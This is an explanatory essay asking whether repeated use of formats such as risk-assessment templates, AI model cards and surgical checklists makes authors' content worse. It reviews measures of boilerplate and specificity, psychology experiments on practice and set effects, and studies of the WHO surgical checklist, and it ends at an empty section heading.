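# Does fluency with a reasoning format degrade the quality of content?

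## What is the worry, and what would count as evidence for it?

A reasoning format is a fixed set of headings, questions or steps that an author must work through, such as a checklist, a risk template or a model card. Hospitals, auditors, employers and AI developers use these formats so that authors do not overlook things and readers know where to look. The same people tend to fill in the same format many times, and they become fluent, meaning that they complete it quickly and easily. The worry is that fluency leads to box-ticking, which is completing a format without doing the thinking or checking it is meant to prompt.

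An invented case shows what might go wrong and why it is hard to be sure that anything has. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes a form for employers in its *Risk assessment template* (2019), with six questions about each hazard and a column for marking the action as done. Suppose a newcomer and an experienced author each fill it in for the same welding workshop.

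| Question on the form | Newcomer | Practised author |
|---|---|---|
| What are the hazards? | Smoke from welding stainless steel at bench three | Welding fume |
| Who might be harmed and how? | Both welders, and the apprentice who sweeps up next to them; they breathe it in | Employees, contractors and visitors, by inhalation |
| What are you already doing to control the risks? | Extractor arm, but it does not reach the end of the bench, where the long pieces go | Local exhaust ventilation in place, with yearly examination; masks available |
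| What further action do you need to take? | Longer arm? Ask the supplier | Continue to monitor |
| Who needs to carry out the action? | (blank) | Site manager |
| When is the action needed by? | (blank) | Ongoing |

The practised author remembered contractors and visitors, noted the yearly examination of the ventilation and put somebody in charge. The newcomer did none of that, but only the newcomer recorded that the extractor arm is too short, which is the fact a manager could act on tomorrow. Content quality means how far the completed format is true, specific to the case and useful for a decision. By that definition, the practised author gained some coverage but lost rather more specificity. This does not show that practice caused the difference, since this author may have written like that from the first day.

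The definition does not depend on length. HSE advises employers to keep the record simple, and offers a model: a brief note that pairs welding fume with the ventilation that controls it. HSE's *Risk assessment template and examples* rules out copying an example and putting the company's name on it, which would neither satisfy the law nor protect employees.

### What the formats look like

A risk assessment sets out a hazard, the people exposed to it, the present controls and the next action. AI developers write much longer ones. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a fill-in document from an organisation that evaluates AI models, commits a hypothetical developer to a full risk assessment before each release and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. Much of the wording is ready to use, but the developer has to supply the reasons.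 For example, where the framework lists the moments in training that trigger a lighter round of tests, it leaves a bracketed placeholder for the developer's justification. A developer could keep all the wording and put something perfunctory in the brackets. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also produce a Safety and Security Model Report before release and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, update it as risks evolve, so they will get a lot of practice at writing these documents.

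A model card is a structured document describing an AI model's purpose, training, evaluation and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record with nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, the card's author lists uses for which the model is unsuitable, such as on texts below a certain length. A system card is a longer report on capabilities, risks and safeguards that an AI developer publishes with a major model.

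A forecast rationale is the written argument for a probability. A forecaster asked how likely a strike is to end by Friday might note how often such strikes end within a week, list what makes this one different, and finish with a probability and the news that would change it.

The worry is that repeated use of a format makes an author's content worse. This is narrower than the complaint in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, an essay on AI documentation, which argues that weak system cards make safety language "too fluent", so that public confidence no longer depends on the evidence. That complaint is about smooth prose, which a press office can produce on its first attempt, without repeated use of a format.

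### Measuring content

Nobody can measure content quality directly across thousands of documents, so researchers count things that should correlate with it. The crudest measure is the fill rate, the share of a format's sections or items that contain any entry. In the welding example, the newcomer answered four of the six questions, a fill rate of 67 per cent. The practised author's fill rate is 100 per cent, because "ongoing" counts as an answer.

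Real documents show the same weakness. The tables in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) list cybersecurity tests by several AI developers. One developer reported its results in great detail and included figures for other AI systems. The cyber section in the card for Meta's Llama model also counts as filled, though it had minimal details and no quantitative results.

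Reviewers can improve on counting how many sections are filled in by scoring each section against a list of what it should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored AI developers' reports on their chemical and biological tests this way, and found all of them weaker on giving examples of test material and on describing the conditions under which testers tried to draw out a model's abilities. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. However, writers who know the list can presumably learn to cover its items by rote too.

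Stickiness is how closely a document resembles the previous one by the same author or organisation. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, measured it in the 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file with the securities regulator. They counted the words in every sentence that shares at least one eight-word phrase with the company's filing from the year before. Those words made up 67 per cent of the text in the median filing. A high figure could equally reflect a lazy author or an unchanged business, and Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures directly captures how useful the content is.

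Boilerplate consists of standard phrases that would fit many cases equally well. It is usually scored as the share of a text made up of common four-word phrases. For example, a firm's assessment might contain this sixteen-word entry: "Suitable controls are in place. The extractor arm does not reach the end of bench three." Suppose that "suitable controls are in" and "controls are in place" appear in most of the firm's other assessments, and that no other four-word phrase in the entry does. These two overlapping phrases cover five words, so the score is 5/16, or 0.31. The score would be the same if the author had written "bench four" by mistake, because it doesn't measure whether the text is true.

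The exact counting rule can change the score substantially. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, applied the idea to annual reports from 42 countries, counting every word of any sentence that contains a common phrase. Joining the two sentences above with "but" gives an entry of seventeen words. It scores 5/17, or 0.29, by the phrase rule and 17/17, or 1, by the sentence rule, although the author has added only a conjunction.

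Lang and Stice-Lawrence counted a phrase as boilerplate if it appeared in at least 60 per cent of a country's reports, but excluded phrases found in more than 80 per cent, since those are mostly plain grammar ("as a result of") or wording that regulators require. They also corrected for length, because stock phrases make up a smaller part of a longer report, and checked that sentences with informative numbers were not driving the results. If required wording is not excluded, the score cannot fall below a certain level, which is about 0.3 in FRC's *Understandability and useability of auditor's reports*, an analysis for the UK's audit regulator. A boilerplate score is therefore hard to interpret on its own and much more useful for comparing reports under the same rule. Companies with less boilerplate tended to have more easily traded shares and more analysts following them, which is some reason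 to think the measure picks up something readers care about.

Specificity is the density of names, numbers and details that apply only to the case at hand. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures it in the risk sections of company filings. A computer counts the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and divides the total by the number of words. A company that names Microsoft as its supplier in China scores higher than one that mentions "one supplier" in one of its "geographic segments". Accounting students who scored a random sample by hand largely agreed with the computer, and share prices moved more in the days around filings with more specific risk sections.

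Still, the sentence about the extractor arm would score zero because it contains no person, place, organisation, sum or date, while "Reviewed by J. Patel on 4 March" would score well.

Two other methods do not rely on counting words. In the first, hospital researchers watch whether staff carry out each step on a checklist and compare that with the boxes the staff ticked. This works for actions, if people behave the same when watched, but an observer cannot see whether an author has thought about a hazard.

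Forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Since 2007 Morgan Stanley has required its share analysts to add an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation to their central one. Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan found in 2015 that when the two extremes were further apart, the central valuation tended to be further off a year later, so the analysts had some sense of the risk. Hope and colleagues repeated the test and found that the result held only for companies whose own risk sections were more specific. That is good evidence that specificity helps a reader. However, outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a risk assessment, because accidents are rare and a good assessment may have prevented one.

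### Other causes of thin content

If the entries in some format do get thinner over the years by at least one of these measures, fluency is one possible explanation. There are several others, most of them fairly mundane.

Wording may repeat because the facts have not changed. If the workshop has the same bench and the same short arm as last year, an honest author will write much the same entry. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* draws on more than 23,000 filings by American investment funds from 2011 to 2022 and finds that roughly 80 per cent of the language in the sections on strategy and risk is recycled. It argues that this does not mean the system is failing. A fund that has kept its strategy has no reason to describe it in new words, and new words might lead an investor to look for a change that never took place.

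Candour can also harm the writer or their company. Hope and colleagues found that companies with more to lose from informing their competitors wrote less specific risk sections. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for this when they designed the model card, saying that its opening section should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. Lang and Stice-Lawrence cite the chairman of the body that sets international accounting standards, who complained of text that serves to limit legal or reputational exposure. An author with these concerns may think carefully about the content but disclose little of it. Newcomers may not yet know the legal risks. If they became less candid as they learned about liability, the change would look exactly like an effect of fluency with the form.

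Writing can also get worse over time because the rules change, not because authors become practiced at the format. Between 1996 and 2013, the median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000, boilerplate and stickiness rose, and specificity fell. These trends fit the idea that practice dulls authors, but Dyer and colleagues traced virtually all of the growth in length to three topics on which regulators had imposed new requirements (fair value, internal controls and risk factors). The same topics also explained much of the change in boilerplate, stickiness and specificity. Companies with little risk to report responded to the new risk-factor rule with especially generic text, since they had to include the section but had little to put in it.

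Text may also come from a tool, such as a copy function or a language model. This explanation partly overlaps with fluency, because a practised author has many old entries to copy from, though a newcomer with a sample assessment can also copy on the first day. One way to separate copying from slack attention is to give the author a blank form and no access to old entries. The author should then write as well as ever if copying was the only problem, but not if their attention has slackened.

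The arrival of newcomers is perhaps the easiest cause to overlook, since it doesn't require anyone to change. Suppose ten authors each put 8 specific facts into their entries, and the next year ten newcomers join them and put in 4 each. The average falls from 8 to (10 × 8 + 10 × 4) / 20 = 6, although the original ten still put in 8 each. This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from who is in the sample. Comparing the two groups in the second year can lead to the opposite mistake. The experienced authors put in 8 facts and the newcomers 4, so someone may conclude that practice doubles specificity, even though no author has improved.

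Both mistakes are easy to make with corporate sustainability reports, the mostly voluntary accounts companies give of their social and environmental record. Kim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?*, used language models to analyse more than 15,000 reports from over 2,100 American companies. As reporting spread, the average report became less specific and less quantitative, partly because many companies were reporting for the first time and wrote less detailed reports. Companies that had been reporting for longer wrote more concrete reports, but mainly because the companies that started early differed from those that started later.

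### Following the same authors

The remedy is to measure within-author change, meaning change in the same author's or organisation's work over time, and to subtract the calendar trend, meaning whatever happened to everybody's reports in those years regardless of practice. In the example of the twenty authors, the first step removes the apparent decline, because each of the original ten stays at 8. The second step is needed because outside events can also change the same authors' work. Dyer and colleagues found much the same trends in a constant sample of companies, so newcomers did not cause them, and new regulation accounted for a large part of the change.

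In symbols, the content that author *i* produces in year *t* might be written as

*y*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *c*(*t*) + *f*(*n*),

where *a* is the author's own usual level, *c* is the calendar trend and *f* is the effect of having completed the format *n* times before. The question about fluency is a question about *f* alone.

Suppose some busy authors wrote 50 assessments each between 2023 and 2025, and their specific facts per entry fell from 8 to 6. Occasional authors in the same organisation wrote 5 each, and theirs fell from 7 to 6.5. Both groups had the same rules and the same lawyers, so the occasional authors' drop of 0.5 is a fair estimate of how much facts per entry would have fallen over the period without practice. If anything it is a little high, since they had some practice too. The busy authors' additional drop of 1.5 is associated with practice. If the occasional authors'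 figure had also fallen by 2, practice would explain none of the decline.

The sustainability researchers applied a test of this kind. Kim reports in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* that most of the association between experience and better reports disappeared once the team isolated change within each company and removed calendar trends. A modest gain remained in the first few years, with less puffery, more tables and slightly greater specificity. Companies that kept reporting became less specific and less quantitative over the period, but that alone does not show that practice caused the decline, because calendar trends could also have caused it.

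Yearly reports limit what such a test can show, because a company that reports every year gains exactly one year of practice per calendar year. A small, steady decline caused by practice therefore looks the same as one that affects every company. Only a change in the trend, such as an early gain that then stops, is easy to distinguish. Years of reporting also don't reliably measure a writer's practice, since a company's tenth report may be written by someone in their first job. The decisive test of fluency would follow the same writers over time and account for calendar trends by comparing them with others who practised more or less over the same period. It would also hold constant the facts of the case and the consequences of being candid.

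## Why might practice with a format dull thinking, or sharpen it?

In a laboratory, psychologists can randomly assign people different amounts of practice and then give everyone the same problem, which nobody can do with ten years of company reports. The problems are much simpler than a risk assessment, but the experiments show several ways in which *f*(*n*), the effect of practice, could fall or rise. Sociologists of organisations offer ways to explain empty paperwork without *f*.

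### Remembering the answer instead of working it out

A child who adds 4 and 3 counts up to 7 at first, and after enough repetitions simply remembers the answer. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, built a general account of practice on this change. Each time a person deals with a problem, memory stores a separate record of the occasion, and meeting the problem again brings the records back. Calculation and memory then race, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. With more records there is a better chance that one of them comes back quickly, so response times fall steeply at first and then level off:

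*RT* = *a* + *b* × *N*^(−*c*)

*RT* is the response time, *N* the number of encounters with the problem, *a* the fastest time the person can reach, *b* the time that practice can save, and *c* the rate of learning.

Logan tested this with alphabet arithmetic, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners count through the alphabet, taking 400 to 500 milliseconds a letter. Participants saw each of 80 problems 72 times over twelve sessions. For true equations that add 2, the fitted response time falls from about 2.4 seconds at the first encounter to 1.4 at the tenth and 0.9 at the last. By the twelfth session, adding 5 took barely longer than adding 2, so people had evidently stopped counting. In a thirteenth session, with letters from the other half of the alphabet, they again took about 400 milliseconds a letter. Participants had learned the answers to particular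 problems and had not become much better at counting.

Rickard ran similar experiments in 1997 and disputed the mathematics, because the curve fitted calculation and memory separately but not the whole course of practice. However, Rickard also found that participants had switched completely to memory by about the sixtieth encounter with a problem, and that what they learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised.

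If a template works the same way, an author who reads "welding fume" will remember "local exhaust ventilation" before thinking about the extractor arm. The author will probably still think about an unfamiliar hazard as much as a newcomer would. The danger is that a familiar case has changed and the remembered answer no longer fits. This can't happen in alphabet arithmetic, where A + 2 is always C, so remembering the answers did no harm there.

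The theory also implies that variety protects an author from relying on memory. It predicts that when people remember conflicting answers, they ignore them and go back to working the problem out. In another of Logan's experiments, some participants always judged whether a string of letters was a word, while others alternated between that question and whether they could pronounce it. Those who began with the word question and then alternated gained less speed from repetition. An author whose workshops differ widely is therefore likely to keep thinking about each one. The risk is greatest for an author who has correctly written "ventilation adequate" forty times, because those remembered answers all agree.

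### When a familiar method hides a better one

People can also apply a practised method to new problems and miss an easier method. Psychologists call this the set effect. The classic demonstration is a series of puzzles that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, in which people measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars. The jar sizes below come from *Mind the Trap*, a later study that used similar puzzles.

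| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | Long method: B − A − 2C | Short method: A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Either method works | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the short method works | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

*Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that after five practice problems, over 80 per cent of Luchins's participants missed the short method when both it and the practised method would work. When only the short method worked, 64 per cent failed to solve the problem, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the practice.

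Luchins thought that practice beyond a single problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to do between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method both times when either worked | Solved the problem that only the short method solves |
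|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that flexibility declines steadily with practice, and on their overall score it does, but the two measures in the table show different patterns. Most of the drop in use of the short method came after a single practice problem, before anyone could have become fluent. Outright failure appeared only after 20 or 40 problems, by which time the students were quick (those with 40 took 18 seconds over their last practice problem, against 32 seconds for those with one). An author might therefore settle into a usual answer almost at once, but lose the ability to find another only after long practice. This reading is tentative because each group had only about 14 students and the trend in outright failure barely reached statistical significance. The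 students with 40 problems also spent up to half an hour longer on the task and may have been tired, although they were still getting faster.

The damage was partly reversible. Only 24 of the 81 students used the short method both times before they met the problem that the long method can't solve, but 44 did afterwards. Luchins had found that a warning, "don't be blind", also helped. Someone filling in a risk form seldom gets a prompt of this kind. "Local exhaust ventilation in place" is an acceptable entry whether or not the arm reaches the end of the bench, and the writer gets no sign that there was a better one.

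Students with twenty minutes' practice are not experts, so Bilalić and colleagues tested the same idea on chess players. They set up positions with a well-known winning manoeuvre and a less familiar, better one. The familiar solution cut the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, though stronger players were less affected. Eye-tracking suggests why players find the effect hard to notice. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that they kept looking at the parts of the board that fitted their first idea even while they believed they were searching for alternatives.

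The effect also has limits. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013), every expert avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. By analogy, practised authors should catch a plainly wrong entry more reliably than a second-best one.

These results suggest that it matters whether an author has become good at the format or the subject. Somebody who has filled in two hundred welding forms may know the form thoroughly but know little about welding. The chess studies suggest that a favourite answer keeps people from seeing better ones, and that deep knowledge of the subject protects against this. In most jobs, people develop favourite answers as they learn the subject, so practice could dull or sharpen their thinking overall.

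### Responding to the look of a request

The Harvard psychologist Ellen Langer thought that people often react to the form of a message without taking in its meaning. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on 120 people about to use a library photocopier. An experimenter asked to go first and gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason and 94 per cent with the real one. When it was large, 24 per cent agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42 per cent with the real one.

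The data are much too weak to prove that any "because" will do, as popular accounts claim. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The 33-percentage-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 14 points. The claim that people stop being mindless when the favour is large rests on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

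Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, revisited the copying-machine experiment with 220 people in three studies and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. However, Folkes changed the wording, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is hard to dispute or test.

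A person at a copier who accepts an empty reason is more like a manager signing off a form than the person who wrote it. In another of Langer's experiments, which was closer to paperwork, the team collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that about two-thirds were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only request was that it be returned to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who received it as an unsigned request returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in a less familiar style. The difference is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, and most secretaries returned the memo even in the less familiar styles, perhaps out of politeness.

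Langer and colleagues believed that repetition produces such responses, but they did not vary how much repetition participants had. Their idea predicts entries that look like reasons but have no substance. For example, a developer might fill the bracket in METR's draft framework with "because these testing points are appropriate". If the copier result is real, such entries should be most common when the author has little at stake.

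### Guidance that gets in an expert's way

Templates help beginners by telling them what to consider next, but experts may already have a good order. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews experiments in which teaching aids that helped novices stopped helping, or did harm, once learners knew more. In one, trade apprentices learned to program simple electrical circuits. Beginners did better by studying worked solutions, but after more training, apprentices did better by solving the problems themselves. The usual explanation is that experienced learners have to reconcile the guidance with what they already know, which takes attention away from the problem.

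This predicts that a template can interrupt an expert's own way of thinking through a problem. A safety engineer might mentally follow a steel plate through the workshop, from delivery to grinding, and notice that the longest plates stick out beyond the extractor. A form that lists hazards first and people second interrupts that train of thought. The engineer's tenth form need not be worse than the first, but either could be worse than the engineer's plain account of the job. This loss only affects people who follow the prompts, so an expert who ticks the boxes without reading them would avoid it but have a different problem. The experiments also measured what people learned, and their results may not carry over to the quality of what people write.

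Pierre Dillenbourg, who studies learning in groups, raised a related concern in *Over-scripting CSCL* (2002). Teachers often give groups a script, which might have one student propose an answer and another criticise it before they swap roles. Dillenbourg warned that too detailed a script can disrupt the conversation it was meant to improve, and that students may go through the steps with no shared goal. In a risk workshop, for example, people could take turns without ever arguing. But his argument is about how scripts are designed and isn't based on an experiment on practice. The problems he describes could appear the first time a group uses a script.

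### Checklists run from memory

Airline pilots have had far more practice with checklists than any student has had with water jars. In normal operation, crews commonly set the controls from memory and then use a checklist to verify the settings. One pilot reads out an item, and another checks it and answers.

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA based on observed flights and interviews with pilots, described how this second look decays. Some pilots recited the list without reading the card, or ran several items together. Others looked at a control and saw what they expected to see. A pilot who has found the flap lever in the right place on a thousand flights may "see" it there even when it isn't.

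Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, observed 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from procedure. Of these, 194 involved checklists, or about three per flight. They included answering without looking and running the list from memory.

Of this evidence, the cockpit studies come closest to real box-ticking. A pilot can say "set" without anybody having looked, so a record of the answers would show every item as completed. The studies also fit Logan's account well, since a pilot who has nearly always found an item in order will remember the same answer each time. But they cannot show how much of the problem comes from practice, because nearly everyone in an airline cockpit is highly practised, which left no beginners for comparison. Crews also face interruptions and pressure to leave on time. A beginner might look at every lever and still miss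 more of the ones that are wrongly set.

### What practice leaves room for

Practice could plausibly improve content. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, has little room, so if the mechanics of a task use less of it, more is left for the substance. Crooks and McNeil, whose own results point the other way, cite studies in which practice freed people to notice new features of a problem, devise new methods and suppress habitual answers that did not fit. According to one version of this theory, flexibility should fall during early practice and recover once the method becomes automatic. They found no such recovery within 40 problems, though they allow that it might take more.

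Research on handwriting gives some support to the idea that fluency frees memory for content. Bourdin and Fayol (1994), in *Is Written Language Production More Difficult than Oral Language Production?*, asked people to recall lists of words aloud or on paper. Children remembered fewer words when they had to write them. Adults did about equally well both ways, but they too remembered less when they had to write in an unfamiliar style of capitals. So forming the letters had been using up memory needed to recall the words. Graham, Berninger and colleagues (1997) studied 600 schoolchildren and found that those with better handwriting and spelling tended to write better compositions, although such children may differ in other ways.

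Applied to a template, this suggests that newcomers spend attention on what "residual risk" means and which column it goes in, while practised writers already know this and can think about the work at the bench. The gain should come early and then level off, because there is little to learn about a form with six questions.

Evidence from the experimental psychologists Srdan Medimorec and Evan Risko seems to point the other way. In *Effects of Disfluency in Writing* (2016), they had skilled typists write essays with both hands or with only one. Typing with one hand slowed people down and made their vocabulary somewhat more sophisticated on computerised measures, perhaps because they had longer to find each word.

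This is very weak evidence about reasoning. "The apparatus terminates prematurely" contains rarer words than "the arm is too short" but is a worse entry. The experimenters did not test whether the slower essays had better arguments or fewer false statements. They also slowed the typing, whereas practice with a template mainly speeds up the choice of what to say. A slower keyboard might give someone filling in a risk form time to think of a better word for "ventilation" without prompting them to go and look at bench three.

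Logan's more basic objection to the working-memory account is that beginners perform badly because they lack knowledge, not mental capacity. If that is right, practice helps an author mainly by adding remembered cases, which also bring the old answer to mind too soon. Even if practice does free some attention, it helps only if the author uses that attention to think about the case. The quick students in the water-jar experiment could have used the time they saved to look for a shorter method, but they mostly did not. An author with many more forms to finish may well use the time to start the next one.

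### Hollow forms that need no practice

Sociologists have long argued that the trouble can lie in the organisation as well as in the author's head. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources. Since the procedures may interfere with daily work, organisations tend to decouple the two, using the paperwork to satisfy outsiders while doing the work by other rules.

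Suppose a customer won't sign a contract with a small workshop until it has a written risk assessment. The owner downloads a template that evening, fills in every box with plausible phrases and sends it off without ever mentioning it to the welders. This is the first time the owner has used the format, so fluency can't explain why so little thought went into the assessment. With practice, the owner would probably finish the next one faster, but with no less thought.

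Michael Power, a professor of accounting, took a similar view of inspection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often cannot check the quality of the work itself, so they check the systems meant to control it, and organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. The inspection is then partly a ritual that reassures people whether or not anyone has learned much about the work.

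If Power's account is right, an organisation that learns what inspectors want may add names and dates to its forms, which raises the forms' specificity score without making them more useful to the welders. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of better thinking where inspectors reward details that are easy to check.

Newcomers can also copy hollow wording from their seniors. For *How auditors identify and report key audit matters*, Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg (2023) interviewed 42 senior staff at audit firms about key audit matters, the issues an auditor names in the audit report as among the most significant in that year's audit. International standards leave the choice partly to professional judgement. Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg argue that this lets less experienced auditors copy their seniors, since following a respected colleague is easy to defend. A new auditor could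 then use the firm's standard phrases from the first report onwards, and comparing that report with the auditor's fifth would show no change.

Their study also distinguishes between a routine as people describe it and the routine as they perform it on a given day, which can come to differ. For example, the official procedure might be to inspect each bench and then write the assessment. One busy week somebody writes it at a desk without inspecting the benches, nothing goes wrong, and others do the same. A year later a newcomer learns the desk version as the way things are done. Repetition within the organisation caused this decline, even though the newcomer's own *n* is still zero.

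Drift can also improve a routine. Someone may start asking the apprentice what the form has missed, and colleagues may copy that habit instead. Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg found that experience and professional judgement worked against the pressure towards uniform reports. This supports the case for practice, although senior auditors have some reason to speak well of their own judgement.

The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. Replacing the author, as auditor rotation rules do, should help if the old author was reusing outdated answers from memory, but it should do little if the new author has the same template, seniors and inspector.

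### What to look for in the entries

The explanations differ most in what they predict for newcomers and in when they predict the effect should weaken. An experiment could test these differences by randomly choosing who practises, as some forecasting studies do with training, and by including an unannounced case that looks familiar but has one important fact changed. Several of the mechanisms could operate in the same office.

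| Explanation | Practised author's entries | Newcomer's entries | When the effect should weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answers | Fast, and right until a familiar case changes | Slower, worked out from the case | Cases vary, or the hazard is new |
| Set effect | Acceptable, but limited to the usual hazards and controls | More open to other answers, at least until the first form is done | The usual answer visibly fails, or the author knows the subject deeply |
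| Response to a familiar layout | Shaped like reasons, with little in them | Similar, if the layout is familiar from elsewhere | The author has more at stake |
| Expertise reversal | Worse than the same expert's free account | Better than a newcomer's free account | Experts get fewer prompts |
| Over-scripting | Every step done, little real discussion | Much the same | The script is looser |
| Answering without looking | Complete, with some checks not made | Slower, with more looking but perhaps more mistakes | The answer requires a fresh reading |
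| Freed attention | More detail about the case, with most of the gain early on | Thin, because the form itself takes effort | The author has no time or reason to use the spare attention |
| Decoupling from the work | Hollow | Equally hollow | The work depends on what the form says |
| Audit as ritual | Full of details that are easy to check | The same, once someone explains what inspectors want | Inspectors examine the work itself |
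| Drifting routine | In line with current custom, good or bad | The same, as soon as the newcomer learns the custom | Someone compares the custom with its purpose |

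## What happens to hospital checklists and notes once they are routine?

Airline crews sometimes answer a checklist without looking, but the cockpit studies didn't compare them with beginners. Operating theatres offer better evidence because thousands of hospitals have adopted much the same checklist since 2008, staff record what they completed, and researchers have watched in person or filmed the room to see what happened.

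The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its Surgical Safety Checklist for the whole team to go through aloud. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists its 19 items in three phases.

| Phase | When | What the team confirms or discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | Identity, site, procedure and consent; a mark on the site; a working pulse oximeter, which monitors oxygen in the blood; allergies; breathing risks; the risk of heavy blood loss |
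| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and procedure again; expected difficulties, from the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses in turn; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The name of the procedure; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; labels on specimens; faulty equipment; the main concerns for recovery |

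Most checklist items are matters of fact that somebody can settle by looking, but a few call for judgement. During the time out, for example, the surgeon should mention any critical or unexpected steps. The surgeon may answer "nothing unusual" after thinking about it or out of habit, much like someone filling in an open box on a risk form.

### Does the checklist save lives?

Routine use can make the checklist less effective only if it worked when it was new. Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

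The study had no control group, so something else may have improved at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept it to less than a year to make that unlikely. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The results were much the same whether or not a data collector was in the theatre, but this only partly answers the objection, since the teams knew about the study either way.

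The figures from individual hospitals are harder to explain. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. At one hospital, teams were already taking all six for 94 per cent of patients, and this hardly changed, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The new introductions and briefings may have made the difference, but the researchers couldn't measure how often they took place. If these conversations did reduce complications, they are the valuable part of the checklist, and a tick records them less well than it records the other steps.

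Five years later, a much larger study found little change in deaths or complications after hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. They did so as the province prepared to publish how often each hospital used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with 106,000 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise, but not with a halving.

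Bryce Taylor, a Toronto surgeon who had helped run the WHO study there, replied with three colleagues in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* They argued that Urbach and colleagues had measured too early, that nobody had audited whether hospitals were using the checklist as they claimed, and that the large number of low-risk operations had hidden any benefit to high-risk patients. Taylor recalled that some surgeons at Urbach's institution needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously.

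The complaint about auditing is a good one, but the one about low-risk surgery is weaker because Urbach and colleagues looked at riskier patients separately. The death rate in emergency operations fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent, a relative fall of about 9 per cent, similar to the whole sample's. Longer and shorter comparison periods also gave similar results. Taylor and colleagues also misread a p-value of 0.07 as 93 per cent confidence that about 70 people had died for lack of the checklist. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

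Urbach and colleagues noted that no randomised trial had yet shown the checklist to work. A Norwegian team had run one in 2009 and 2010 but published the results only later. The team introduced the checklist to groups of surgical staff at two hospitals in random order. *Impact of the Norwegian National Patient Safety Program*, a later paper by the same group (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2020), reports that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. The checklist can probably help a good deal when a team really uses it. Ontario's hospitals may have benefited less because many of their teams didn't really use it, although the studies also differ in their patients and in how they counted complications.

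The two famous studies provide little evidence about fluency. Haynes and colleagues resumed data collection in the first week of checklist use, so they were largely observing beginners. Urbach and colleagues covered the fourth to sixth months, by which time a busy team would have run the list many times, but their study can't show whether practice had made the team less attentive or whether it had never been interested.

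### What staff tick and what they do

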